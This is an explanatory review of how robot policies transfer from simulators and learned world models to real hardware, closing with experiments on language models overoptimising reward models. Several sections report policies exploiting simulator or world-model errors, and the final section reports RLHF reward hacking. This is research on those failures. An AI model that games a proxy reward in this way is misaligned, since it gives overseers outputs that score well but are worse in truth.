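In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested transfer from simulator to robot with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They measured how its sensors and motors responded, fitted the constants in a simulator to the measurements, and evolved neural networks in the simulator to avoid obstacles or approach a lamp. For each task they did five runs with no noise in the simulator, five with as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and five with twice as much. The networks' behaviour on the real robot was always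 roughly similar to their behaviour in the simulator, and the match was best when the simulator's noise equalled the measured noise.

Controllers evolved with too little simulated noise can rely on sensor readings that repeat exactly, while those evolved with too much may rely on random jolts that rarely happen in reality, for example to free the robot from a corner. The three researchers graded the match between simulated and real behaviour by eye, so the results are suggestive rather than precise. They also say that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

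Jakobi later developed *minimal simulations*, which model only the few features that a behaviour needs and vary everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on one of the varied features does badly, so evolution discards it. Jakobi used this method to evolve a walking controller for an eight-legged robot. The method works only if the designer can tell in advance which features the behaviour needs.

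Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe another solution, the *transferability approach*, which leaves the simulator unchanged and predicts where it is wrong. The researchers run a few gaits on the robot and measure how much each differs from its simulated version. They then fit a statistical model to predict this difference for gaits they have not run on the robot. An evolutionary algorithm searches for gaits that score well on both simulated performance and predicted agreement with the robot, and the researchers choose from the resulting trade-offs.

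In a longer paper on the method, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux reported good controllers for a wheeled robot's navigation task and for a four-legged walking robot with eight motors. Each task took only about ten tests on the real robot. The method steers the search away from behaviours the simulator models badly but doesn't correct the simulator, so it won't find an excellent gait if the simulator models that gait badly.

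### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, review the causes that roboticists have identified since then. The main ones are:

| Source | In a typical simulator | On a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Bodies touch at points and follow a simple friction rule | Surfaces deform, and friction changes with sliding speed |
| Actuators | Motors deliver the commanded force at once | Motors lag, gears have slack, and force drops with battery voltage |
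| Sensing | Noise is simple and independent from one reading to the next | Errors depend on light, temperature and motion, and persist over time |
| Appearance | Scenes are clean, with generic materials | Scenes are cluttered, with reflections and lens distortion |
| Success criteria | The program knows every position and collision exactly | A person or a sensor has to judge the result |

Differences between the simulator and reality in contact, actuators, sensing and appearance contribute to the dynamics gap because they affect what will happen. A difference in success criteria is an objective gap. Some causes are easy to overlook. Motor firmware often contains filters that the manufacturer doesn't disclose, and laboratories add virtual walls that stop the real robot but don't exist in the simulator.

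Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" only for these differences between the two environments, and call the resulting difference in a policy's score the *performance gap*. A robust policy can perform equally well in both environments despite a large reality gap, so engineers don't need a perfect simulator, and some of the remedies below leave the simulator's errors in place.

A test on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot shows the effect of sensing errors. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026), the robot searched part of a university floor for objects such as a fridge or a laptop. It succeeded in 45.5% of 66 trials, compared with 53.9% in an earlier simulated benchmark. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the real test added small objects, which are harder to find. In two trials the operator had to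 stop the robot from walking into a glass wall it had not detected. Its depth camera had a usable range of 3 metres, compared with 5 in the simulator. Success also varied more between the two starting points, at 58% and 33%, than between simulation and reality.

### Wrong on level, right on order

A cleaner comparison runs the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and on a real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) did this with the SO-101, a small 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150, and a *digital twin*, a simulator built to match one particular set-up. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. Four of the five policies were vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These four learned the tasks by imitating people who steered the simulated arm. The fifth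 was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote code to control the arm and used one of the other four policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

Hickok laid out 45 arrangements of objects on a real table to match 45 simulated ones, and ran every policy once on each.

| Policy | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the robot (of 45) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
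| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

Every policy did better in simulation than on the real robot, but the policies ranked in the same order in both. For individual arrangements, the simulated and real outcomes agreed between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot. Hickok attributes much of this gap to two errors in the simulator. The real bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place, and many of the larger objects were simulated at 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size.

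A simulator can misstate every policy's success rate and still rank the policies correctly if its errors are similar across policies. The errors don't have to be equal, because policy A stays ahead of policy B in simulation as long as A's real lead is bigger than the extra amount by which the simulator overstates B. On the real arm, Galaxea 0.5 beat GR00T N1.7 by 29 points. The simulator overstated GR00T by 18 points more than it overstated Galaxea, so Galaxea's lead shrank to 11 points in simulation.

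A simulator like this is good enough for choosing between policies, picking the best version from a training run, or rejecting a design change that hurts performance. But engineers can't use it to determine whether a robot will succeed often enough to be useful. GR00T, for example, succeeded 56% of the time in simulation but only 24% of the time on a real robot.

Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match between two rankings is unlikely to be luck. But on the real arm, π0.5 had only one more success than MolmoAct2, and another 45 trials could easily reverse their order. Even the agent's lead over Galaxea 0.5 on the real arm could be due to chance.

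Other studies from 2026 also find large errors in simulated success rates, in either direction, but a mostly correct ranking of policies. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulated success rates were off by 31 points on average, yet the better of two policies scored higher in simulation in 8 of 9 comparisons. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low but ranked three policies correctly on both tasks. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports even larger underestimates. On a dish-stacking task, two policies that never failed on the real robot scored 34% and 64% in simulation, and a third that succeeded 40% of the time there scored zero in simulation.

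A simulator's ranking of policies doesn't always carry over to real robots. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 between simulation and reality, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hickok also cites a study with 1,115 real trials in which SIMPLER, a simulator that had ranked policies well in its original tests, agreed only weakly with the real robot. Some of this weakness may come from the real trials. When several policies are about equally good, a few lucky attempts can reorder them, so even a perfect simulator would seem to get the ranking wrong. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore favours a measure that penalises each misordered pair according to the real difference in performance between the two policies. Even if a simulator ranks policies well in one set-up, it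 is safest to check it again in the next.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

Weighing the bin would have removed one error in Hickok's twin. Engineers call this kind of correction *system identification*. They record how the robot responds to known commands, then adjust the simulator's masses, friction and delays until it responds the same way.

The recordings have to include movements that depend on the properties being measured. According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI*, slow motion through empty air provides little information about how fast the motors can react, and a grasp that never slips provides little about friction. Different combinations of motor strength and load can also produce nearly the same motion. The monograph recommends fast reversals to test the motors, controlled pushes to measure friction, and lifting known loads to measure inertia.

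An engineer who can't settle on one value for a simulator setting can fit a range of values. SimOpt adjusts the ranges of the simulator's settings until simulated runs of the current policy resemble real ones, retrains the policy on the new ranges, and repeats. On real robots, policies trained this way opened a drawer and fitted a swinging peg into a hole. However, the fit is reliable only in situations the current policy encounters, so a later policy that behaves differently may run into uncorrected simulator errors.

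AI models can now build the simulated scene as well. In Agentic RSR, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turns a video of a robot's workspace into a simulated scene and develops a control program by running it there. The programs succeeded at 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and at 8 of those 10 on the real robots. Video shows shape much better than weight or friction, so tasks that depend on delicate contact still need measurements.

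### Learning a correction

When a simulator lacks a mechanism, engineers can code it by hand, or they can train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real motion and add its output to the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe networks that predict the aerodynamic forces on a fast drone, how a soft robotic arm bends, and the friction and flexing that an idealised arm model leaves out.

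The ASAP system corrects the simulation of a whole humanoid robot. It trains a policy in simulation to copy human movements, runs it on the real robot and records the robot's motion. It then trains a network to alter the commands inside the simulator so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did, and continues training the policy in the corrected simulator. The real robot followed agile movements more accurately than it did with system identification or domain randomisation.

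Such a network may fit the recordings for the wrong reason. If a joint sensor is slightly misaligned, for example, the network may learn to cancel the misalignment at the speeds in the recordings but increase the error at other speeds. *Physical AI* recommends testing the corrected simulator at speeds, loads and points of contact that the recordings do not include.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation makes the policy tolerate uncorrected errors in the simulator. The engineer randomly sets new values for friction, masses, delays or lighting in each simulated episode, so a policy can score well only if it works across the whole range.

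In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether varying friction in simulation helps a walking policy transfer to a real robot. They trained two policies for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. Both trained with varied body measurements, but only one also trained with varied friction. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in 3 of 10 trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none of 10 with the other. On carpet, the two policies performed similarly. The difference on vinyl could be due to chance, since all three falls would occur with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten even if friction training made no difference.

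A second test, in an indoor copy of lunar terrain, gave a clearer result. A policy trained without randomisation walked well on the flat but fell in 9 of 10 attempts to cross the side of a slope. A policy trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees either crossed the slope or stopped partway and stood still. Naik and colleagues suggest it may have learned to stop because the simulator penalised falling.

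Wide ranges of simulator settings can make a policy overcautious, and they may not help if realistic values rarely come up in training. When OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019, it widened the ranges gradually, expanding each one only once the policy could handle the current range. In ten trials, the hand succeeded six times with cubes that needed 15 turns of a face and twice with the hardest cubes, which needed 26. The hand relied on sensors built into the cube, and an ordinary program chose the turns.

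### Staying close to behaviour that works

Another option is to restrict the policy to things the real robot has already done, which avoids most of the simulator's errors. The usual method is to penalise the policy during training for departing from human demonstrations. A weak penalty can still let the policy learn behaviour that works only in the simulator, while a strong one makes it keep the demonstrators' slow or clumsy habits.

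The method in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, called SCORE, tries to avoid this trade-off. It starts from a base policy trained on around 100 human demonstrations of each task with a real robot arm and hand. This policy combines what the robot observes with a list of random numbers to produce an action, so it can respond to the same situation in several ways. SCORE then trains a second network in a simulator to choose the numbers. The second network can make the base policy's best responses much more common, but it can't make the robot do anything far outside the base policy's repertoire. (The main version also allows a small adjustment to each action.)

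The averages over eight tasks, such as pinching a cube and screwing in a light bulb, were:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| RL without a constraint | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RL with a penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Base policy with small learned adjustments | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% |

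The simulator understated SCORE's success. When the task was to pour a ball from one cup into another, the success rate was 22% in simulation and 89% on the robot. This was partly because the real tests were easier. The simulator varied the physics and the objects' starting positions widely, while most of the real tests used a narrower range of positions. Hickok's advice to read simulated success as an upper limit on real success therefore holds only for simulators that overstate success, as the SO-101 twin did.

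The four policies trained in the simulator rank the same way in simulation and on the robot, but the base policy's place among them changes. Unconstrained RL raised the base policy's success by 60 points in simulation but lowered it by 20 on the robot. The unconstrained policy learned, for instance, to strike the table hard and trap a ball in a way that only the simulated physics allowed. Hickok's learned policies imitated demonstrations and never searched the simulator for high scores, which may be one reason their ranking carried over to real robots.

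SCORE can only bring out behaviours that the base policy already has. Using it to steer a bottle-grasping base policy towards picking up a carrot raised success from 22% to 67%, because that policy sometimes pinched a bottle by the neck. SCORE failed with a cup-grasping base policy that never pinched anything. Adding demonstrations in which a person fumbled the cube and tried again did not improve the base policy itself, but raised SCORE's success from 40% to 100%. For this method, demonstrations that include mistakes and recoveries can be more useful than flawless ones.

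### When the simulator was enough

Walking on four legs is the clearest success. Policies for legged robots now routinely transfer from simulator to robot without further training. Naik and colleagues trained theirs in about 11 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, simulating 8,192 robots at once. The policy trained with varied friction walked over concrete, asphalt, pebbles, grass and sand without falling.

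Several features of walking make transfer easier. The main moving parts are rigid, and engineers know their sizes and weights. Naik and colleagues' policies used no cameras, so visual differences between the simulator and the real world could not affect them. If a foot lands slightly off, the policy can correct the error at the next step, which the simulation lemma does not account for. Success is also easy to define as staying upright and moving at the commanded speed.

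Policies trained in simulation handle real objects best when shape and position decide the outcome, as in grasping. Hickok mentions a policy trained without any real demonstrations that picked up and placed real objects 79% of the time. *Physical AI* describes another case, in which a model pretrained only on 630,000 simulated trajectories matched one pretrained largely on real data. In *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5*, stacking bowls and sweeping blocks lost less performance in the move to reality, while hanging mugs and inserting tubes lost a lot across most models. A mug handle has to meet a hook within a small tolerance, and a tube can jam.

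Even the successful transfers rarely relied on the simulator alone. Roboticists call a transfer "zero-shot" if the policy had no further training on the real robot. *Physical AI* points out that real data may still have gone into fitting the simulator, reconstructing the scene or choosing which version of the policy to test. For instance, Hickok's policies never trained on real data from the set-up, but Hickok tuned the simulated copies of about 60 real objects to match the originals.

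### What a few trials can establish

Most of these studies ran few real trials. SCORE screwed in the light bulb in all eight of its attempts, but a policy with a true success rate of 70% would do the same in about one of every 17 sets of eight attempts. Averages over many tasks are more reliable. SCORE's average covers 121 trials, enough to make its lead over the base policy very unlikely to be due to chance.

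Researchers choose tasks that they can simulate, reset and score. This leaves out much of what people would like robots to do, and more trials of the same kind would not fix that. Hickok's set-up has no soft objects, and the real tests used one arm in one room. Other arms of the same model may behave differently because their motors have different offsets. In most of the studies, researchers tested their own method or simulator, and other laboratories have repeated few of the experiments.

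Simulation can make up for some of the missing trials. SureSim uses a small number of matched real and simulated trials to correct the results of many further simulated ones, as a control variate does. *Physical AI* reports that SureSim estimates real success equally precisely with 20 to 25% fewer real trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that the saving depends on how well the simulated outcome of each trial predicts the real one. By the control-variate formula, a saving of 20 to 25% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5. The correlation across all 225 of Hickok's pairs of trials is about 0.46. So a simulator that ranks five policies perfectly may still replace only about a fifth of the real trials needed to find out how good any one of them is.

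## Experiments that compare training on robots, in simulators and in learned world models

A physics simulator contains only the objects and contact rules that someone has programmed, and RL often exploits the ones that are wrong. Some things are also very hard to program. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, give the examples of bags of gravel, the pull-tab on a drinks can and a T-shirt being folded. With a world model, engineers skip the programming and train a neural network to predict what a robot's camera will show after each action. The usual procedure is:

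1. Record a robot as it acts, keeping the camera images and the actions.
2. Train a network to predict the next images from the latest images and the next actions.
3. Start from a real image and let the policy choose an action. Predict the images that follow, let the policy choose again based on those, and continue. This is an *imagined rollout*.
4. Score the rollout with a reward model that judges progress or success from the predicted images, and use RL to update the policy.
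5. Test the policy on the robot and, if necessary, add the new recordings to the training data.

A learned world model predicts images that look like the robot's own camera images, and it can learn that a drawer sticks without anyone programming that behaviour. But it may predict badly where recordings are sparse. The reward model can also be wrong, so the policy can exploit errors in both the predicted dynamics and the reward.

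### Policies that exploit a world model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a policy entirely inside a world model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, with the game itself serving as the real environment. They recorded games played with random actions, trained a network to predict the next frame (in compressed form) and whether the player would die, and evolved a small policy inside that network. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

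Some policies found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from ever firing. They could also make a fireball vanish as it began to form by moving in a certain way, but neither trick works in the real game.

A setting called *temperature* controls how random the network's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures:

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
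|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions score about 210 in the real game, so the policy with the highest score in the model did no better than random there. Raising the temperature makes tricks less reliable, and at 1.15 the policy scored higher in the real game than in the model, but at 1.30 the real score fell again. Jakobi and colleagues had found a similar optimum for noise in their simulator of a wheeled robot. In both cases, finding the optimum required tests in the real environment.

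*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. By this definition, Hickok's simulator was not exploitable for the five policies tested, because it ranked them correctly even though it overrated them all. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof shows that some wrongly ranked pair exists, but not how often training would end up with the worse policy.

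*PlayWorld* (2026), a study of world models trained on a real robot's undirected play, reports that policies in several comparison runs partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high reward in the model. As training continued, these policies could appear to improve while their real success rate fell.

### Defences

Each predicted image becomes an input to the next prediction, so errors build up over an imagined rollout. Engineers can limit this by keeping rollouts short and restarting often from real images. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" within which a policy can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation. But a two-second rollout contains little information about whether a one-minute task will succeed. The policy then depends on a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, and the critic can also be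 wrong.

Another defence is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where their predictions disagree, the data are probably too sparse to trust, so engineers can penalise the policy for going there. But models trained on the same recordings can share a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove a prediction is right. Ha and Schmidhuber say uncertainty estimates help but don't fully solve the problem. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a similar penalty to stretches of a rollout where the predicted video is badly wrong.

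The most direct remedy is to collect fresh real data after each round of training. Amigo and colleagues used RL to search for policies that scored well by exploiting the world model or the reward model, ran those policies on the real robot, and retrained the world model on the recordings. They did this seven times for a humanoid learning to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The seven rounds supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of recordings. People also explored the world model with a virtual-reality headset to find places where it predicted badly. The method resembles the game between policy and simulator that Dann and colleagues analysed.

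### WEVO: three ways to improve one policy

The most informative comparison so far is *WEVO* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to do three tasks: put a bottle in a box on a table, carry a bottle to a basket on the floor, and move a basket to a table with both hands. For each task, a vision-language-action model first learned to imitate 200 demonstrations generated in a photorealistic simulator. The robot then attempted the task with this starting policy until the researchers had 10 successes and 10 failures to keep.

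The experiment used the same RL algorithm to train the starting policy separately in the simulator, on the 20 real recordings, and in a world model adapted with those recordings. Each resulting policy was tested in 20 real trials per task.

| Policy | Bottle to box | Bottle to basket | Moving the basket | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40% | 20% | 10% | 23.3% |
| After RL in the simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
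| After RL on the 20 real recordings | 60% | 45% | 40% | 48.3% |
| After RL in the world model | 85% | 75% | 65% | 75.0% |

The simulator had been good enough to teach the starting policy by imitation, but RL in the same simulator appears to have made the policy worse. Successes fell from 14 to 6 in 60 trials, which is suggestive but could be chance. Chen and colleagues think RL exploited the remaining visual differences between simulation and reality. The simulator also failed to show the progress of the policy trained in the world model. As that policy got better on the real robot, its success in the simulator stayed about level on two tasks and fell on the third.

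Training in the world model probably worked better because the real data were scarce and fixed. The policy trained on the recordings got no further practice on the robot, so it could learn only from actions that the starting policy had already tried. The world model could predict the results of new actions, and the researchers used it to generate 480 practice episodes per task from the 20 recordings, in 15 rounds of 32.

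A variant of the experiment separates the effect of the number of episodes from the effect of which policy generated them. Mean success was 58.3% when the starting policy generated all 480 imagined episodes in advance, and 75.0% when the latest policy generated new episodes in each round. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from training on the outcomes of the policy's latest behaviour, which a real robot could also provide.

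### How far the WEVO result goes

With 20 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the results for single tasks are rough. The means are more reliable, since the world-model policy succeeded in 45 of 60 trials and the policy trained on recordings in 29, a difference that would rarely arise by chance if the two were equally good. But each figure comes from one training run per task, and RL runs that differ only in their random seed can produce policies of quite different quality. More trials of the same policies wouldn't reveal this variation.

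The world model also learned from more than the 20 recordings. It began as a published model that other researchers had trained on real recordings of the same type of humanoid. Chen and colleagues then added 11 hours of simulated play, in which the robot grasped, dropped and walked around objects. Without the play data, mean success fell to 63.3%. The simulator therefore supplied both the demonstrations and the play data used to produce the winning policy.

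The result also depends on the training method. RL in the world model reached 45.0% when the reward was only for final success, instead of a running estimate of progress. Chen and colleagues also tested two earlier world-model methods, which reached 33.3% and 40.0%. All three figures are below the 48.3% from RL on the real recordings.

Most importantly, Chen and colleagues did not test extended practice on the robot. They reasonably argue that free exploration is unsafe for a humanoid, but the imagined episodes lasted at most 60 seconds, so running 480 of them on the robot would take at most eight hours per task, plus resets. The robot had also made more attempts than the 20 recordings show, since collecting 10 successes at the starting policy's measured success rates would take about 25, 50 and 100 attempts on the three tasks. The researchers discarded the surplus failures, which RL on real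 data could have used, although failures alone might not have helped much.

### World-Gymnast: a world model against a simulator

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared RL in a world model with RL in SIMPLER, a simulator built to match the robot arm used in the study. The world model, a network trained on a large collection of real robot recordings, predicted video of each attempt, and GPT-4o judged from that video whether the attempt had succeeded. The starting policy had learned by imitating human demonstrations. An automated test station ran 50 real-robot trials of each policy on each task.

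| Task | Starting policy | After RL in the simulator | After RL in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Unlike in WEVO, RL in the simulator helped on most tasks, raising the mean success rate from 28.5% to 45%. RL in the world model raised it to 67.5%. The training tasks favoured the simulator, which included copies of all four test set-ups, while the world-model training included none of these tasks. The rewards also differed, because the starting policy so rarely completed a task in the simulator that Sharma and colleagues had to give partial credit for progress there. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the quality of the predictions.

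The study didn't run RL on the real arm, so it can't show whether training in a world model works better than training on hardware. It does show that a little real data can help. After the world model had learned from about 100 real attempts at each task, further RL in that model raised success at closing the drawer from 62% to 95%. In another test, the researchers gave the world model only the first camera image and the instruction for closing the drawer. Training on imagined rollouts from that image raised the starting policy's success from 62% to 100%, but generally made it worse at the other tasks.

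### Moving from a simulator to practice on the robot

The first few minutes of training on a real robot can ruin a policy trained in simulation, even though practising on the robot should shrink the dynamics gap as the policy learns. This finding comes from As and colleagues, who carried out more than 100 such training runs with a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car.

The trouble comes from the critic. A critic trained in the simulator overrates some actions on the real robot, and the policy shifts towards them. This takes the robot into situations where the critic's errors are larger, which makes the policy worse still, in what As and colleagues call a "downward spiral". It's a form of model exploitation, because a critic predicts how an action will turn out. Training on hardware doesn't prevent it as long as the policy learns from a critic's predictions.

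Their remedies all give the critic time to catch up. They let the robot run for a few episodes before changing the policy, or mix older data with the new and gradually phase it out. They also update the policy in smaller steps, and only once for every 20 updates of the critic. On all three robots, the slower policy updates worked, while updating both at the same rate failed to improve the policy.

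The arm had to find a cube, grasp it and lift it. After training in simulation, it reached the cube but often failed to grasp it. After about ten minutes of training in the real world, including resets, it succeeded almost every time. The four-legged robot is a weaker example, because the researchers deliberately limited its training in simulation so that it would still have something to learn in the real world.

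### Sustained practice on real robots

The best results from hardware training come from studies that gave robots many hours of practice. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The robots first learned from demonstrations, then attempted the tasks while people labelled each attempt a success or a failure. A critic learned from these labels to predict how much longer the task would take. The researchers used the critic to mark each action as better or worse than usual, retrained the policy with these marks as an extra input, and then set that input to "better" when the robots ran. The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts without copying them.

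On the espresso task and the harder laundry task, the practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For espresso, the robot made 414 attempts alone and 429 in which an expert could step in to correct it, so some of the gain may come from the corrections. But folding T-shirts and shorts improved without corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number folded per hour by 50%, with a success rate above 90%. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after one round of practice and doubled after two, so a short experiment would have been misleading. One trained policy later made espresso for 13 hours straight.

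Amin and colleagues report the number of attempts instead of training hours. If every folding attempt had used its full 200 seconds, the 600 attempts would have taken 33 robot-hours, or a little over eight hours on the four robots they used.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, do report the hours, for eight tasks that include pouring, folding towels and boxes, and unscrewing a nut:

| Stage | Robot hours, all tasks | Mean success afterwards |
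|---|---|---|
| Imitating human demonstrations | 12.5 | 67.8% |
| RL on recorded practice, in repeated batches | 45.3 | 91.8% |
| RL during live practice | 39.5 | 100% |

The finished policies succeeded in all 1,000 test trials. Most tasks had 50 trials for each version of the policy, and a policy that fails one time in 20 would pass 50 in a row about 8% of the time, so some tasks may have a small failure rate that didn't show up in testing. Still, no other study in this comparison was nearly as reliable. A robot trained this way also served orange juice in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

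Lei and colleagues also used a learned model, in a limited role. In the second stage, they accepted a change to the policy only if a model trained on the robot's recordings predicted an improvement of at least 5%. A wrong prediction could let a bad change through, but the next batch of practice on the robot would reveal it.

Neither study trained a policy in a simulator or a world model for the same number of hours, so the two studies show how good a policy can become through practice on a robot, but not whether another method would have matched it.

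### What each comparison holds equal

WEVO holds the real recordings equal across methods, which favours the world model. When no one can collect more data, the best method is the one that learns most from each recording. This agrees with theory, in which model-based methods tend to need fewer real samples when the model can represent the system.

The result is less clear when the methods are given equal time. Chen and colleagues spent 10 hours on training shared by all three tasks, then 17 hours per task adapting the world model and 12 hours per task on RL. Lei and colleagues gave their policies an average of about 12 hours of practice per task. The robots and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a world model doesn't necessarily save time overall, even if it reduces the time spent on the robot.

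In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) included practice on the robot in their comparison and measured the time. They trained a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting and assembling parts. All methods started from the same 20 human demonstrations and used the same robot and reward.

| Method | Mean success | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on the robot alone | 56% | 83 minutes |
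| WMPO, which trains on imagined rollouts | 69% | 547 minutes |
| WorldSample, which combines practice with imagined data | 82% | 64 minutes |

Practice on the robot would probably work better than WMPO for someone with an hour and a half, but someone with a whole day might prefer WMPO. WorldSample beat both. It takes a short stretch of real movement, alters the actions slightly and predicts what the camera would have shown. These predictions stay close to what really happened, and new recordings keep improving the world model. WorldSample also relies less on imagined data while the policy's choice of action is still uncertain.

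The result for practice alone may understate what it can do. Xue and colleagues trained the method, HIL-SERL, until it stopped improving, but it reached only 10% success on their assembly task. Lei and colleagues describe the same method as achieving perfect success on a range of other tasks. The assembly task may have been harder, or the settings may have suited the method less well.

Video world models do badly when computing power is limited. Chen and colleagues' RL runs produced 40 imagined episodes an hour on eight data-centre GPUs, and generating the video took three-quarters of the time. Naik and colleagues simulated thousands of walking robots at once on a single consumer graphics card. A video world model would be a slow way to train a robot on a task that a physics simulator handles well, such as walking.

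None of the comparisons gives each method the same amount of human work. In most of Lei and colleagues' tasks, a person pressed a key whenever the robot succeeded. Chen and colleagues needed nobody to steer the robot for demonstrations, but they had to reconstruct the room in a simulator, define success for each task and mark where each failed recording went wrong. Sharma and colleagues used a test station that runs and scores trials automatically. If more laboratories could automate practice in this way, robots could train overnight without staff, and recordings would be less scarce than they were in WEVO.

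## Experiments on optimising language models against reward models

The quality of a chatbot's advice depends largely on what people think of it, whereas someone can check a robot's folding by looking at the shirt. Training a chatbot takes far more judgements than people can supply, so developers collect some and train a reward model to predict the rest.

### From pairwise choices to a trained policy

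The standard procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. A language model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices.
3. They use RL to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, where R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two responses:

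probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 5 means nothing on its own. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

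*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of the third step. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Developers often subtract a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, which measures in nats how far the trained model has moved from the starting model.

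A reward model can also improve responses without any training. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

A reward model is a model of the judge, so nearly all of its error is an objective gap. It learned from responses that the original language model wrote, and RL moves the language model further and further from those responses. In one early experiment, a language model summarised a forum post by a 28-year-old who wondered if it was too late to take up gymnastics. The summary was a sensible question at 9 nats, but at 260 nats it began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Researchers call the stage at which a higher proxy score brings a worse true outcome *overoptimisation*.

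### A large reward model in place of the human

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses at many points in training, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for its responses.

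The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's own score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well, with d as the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. At 10 nats, the best of 60,000, it falls to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

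Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

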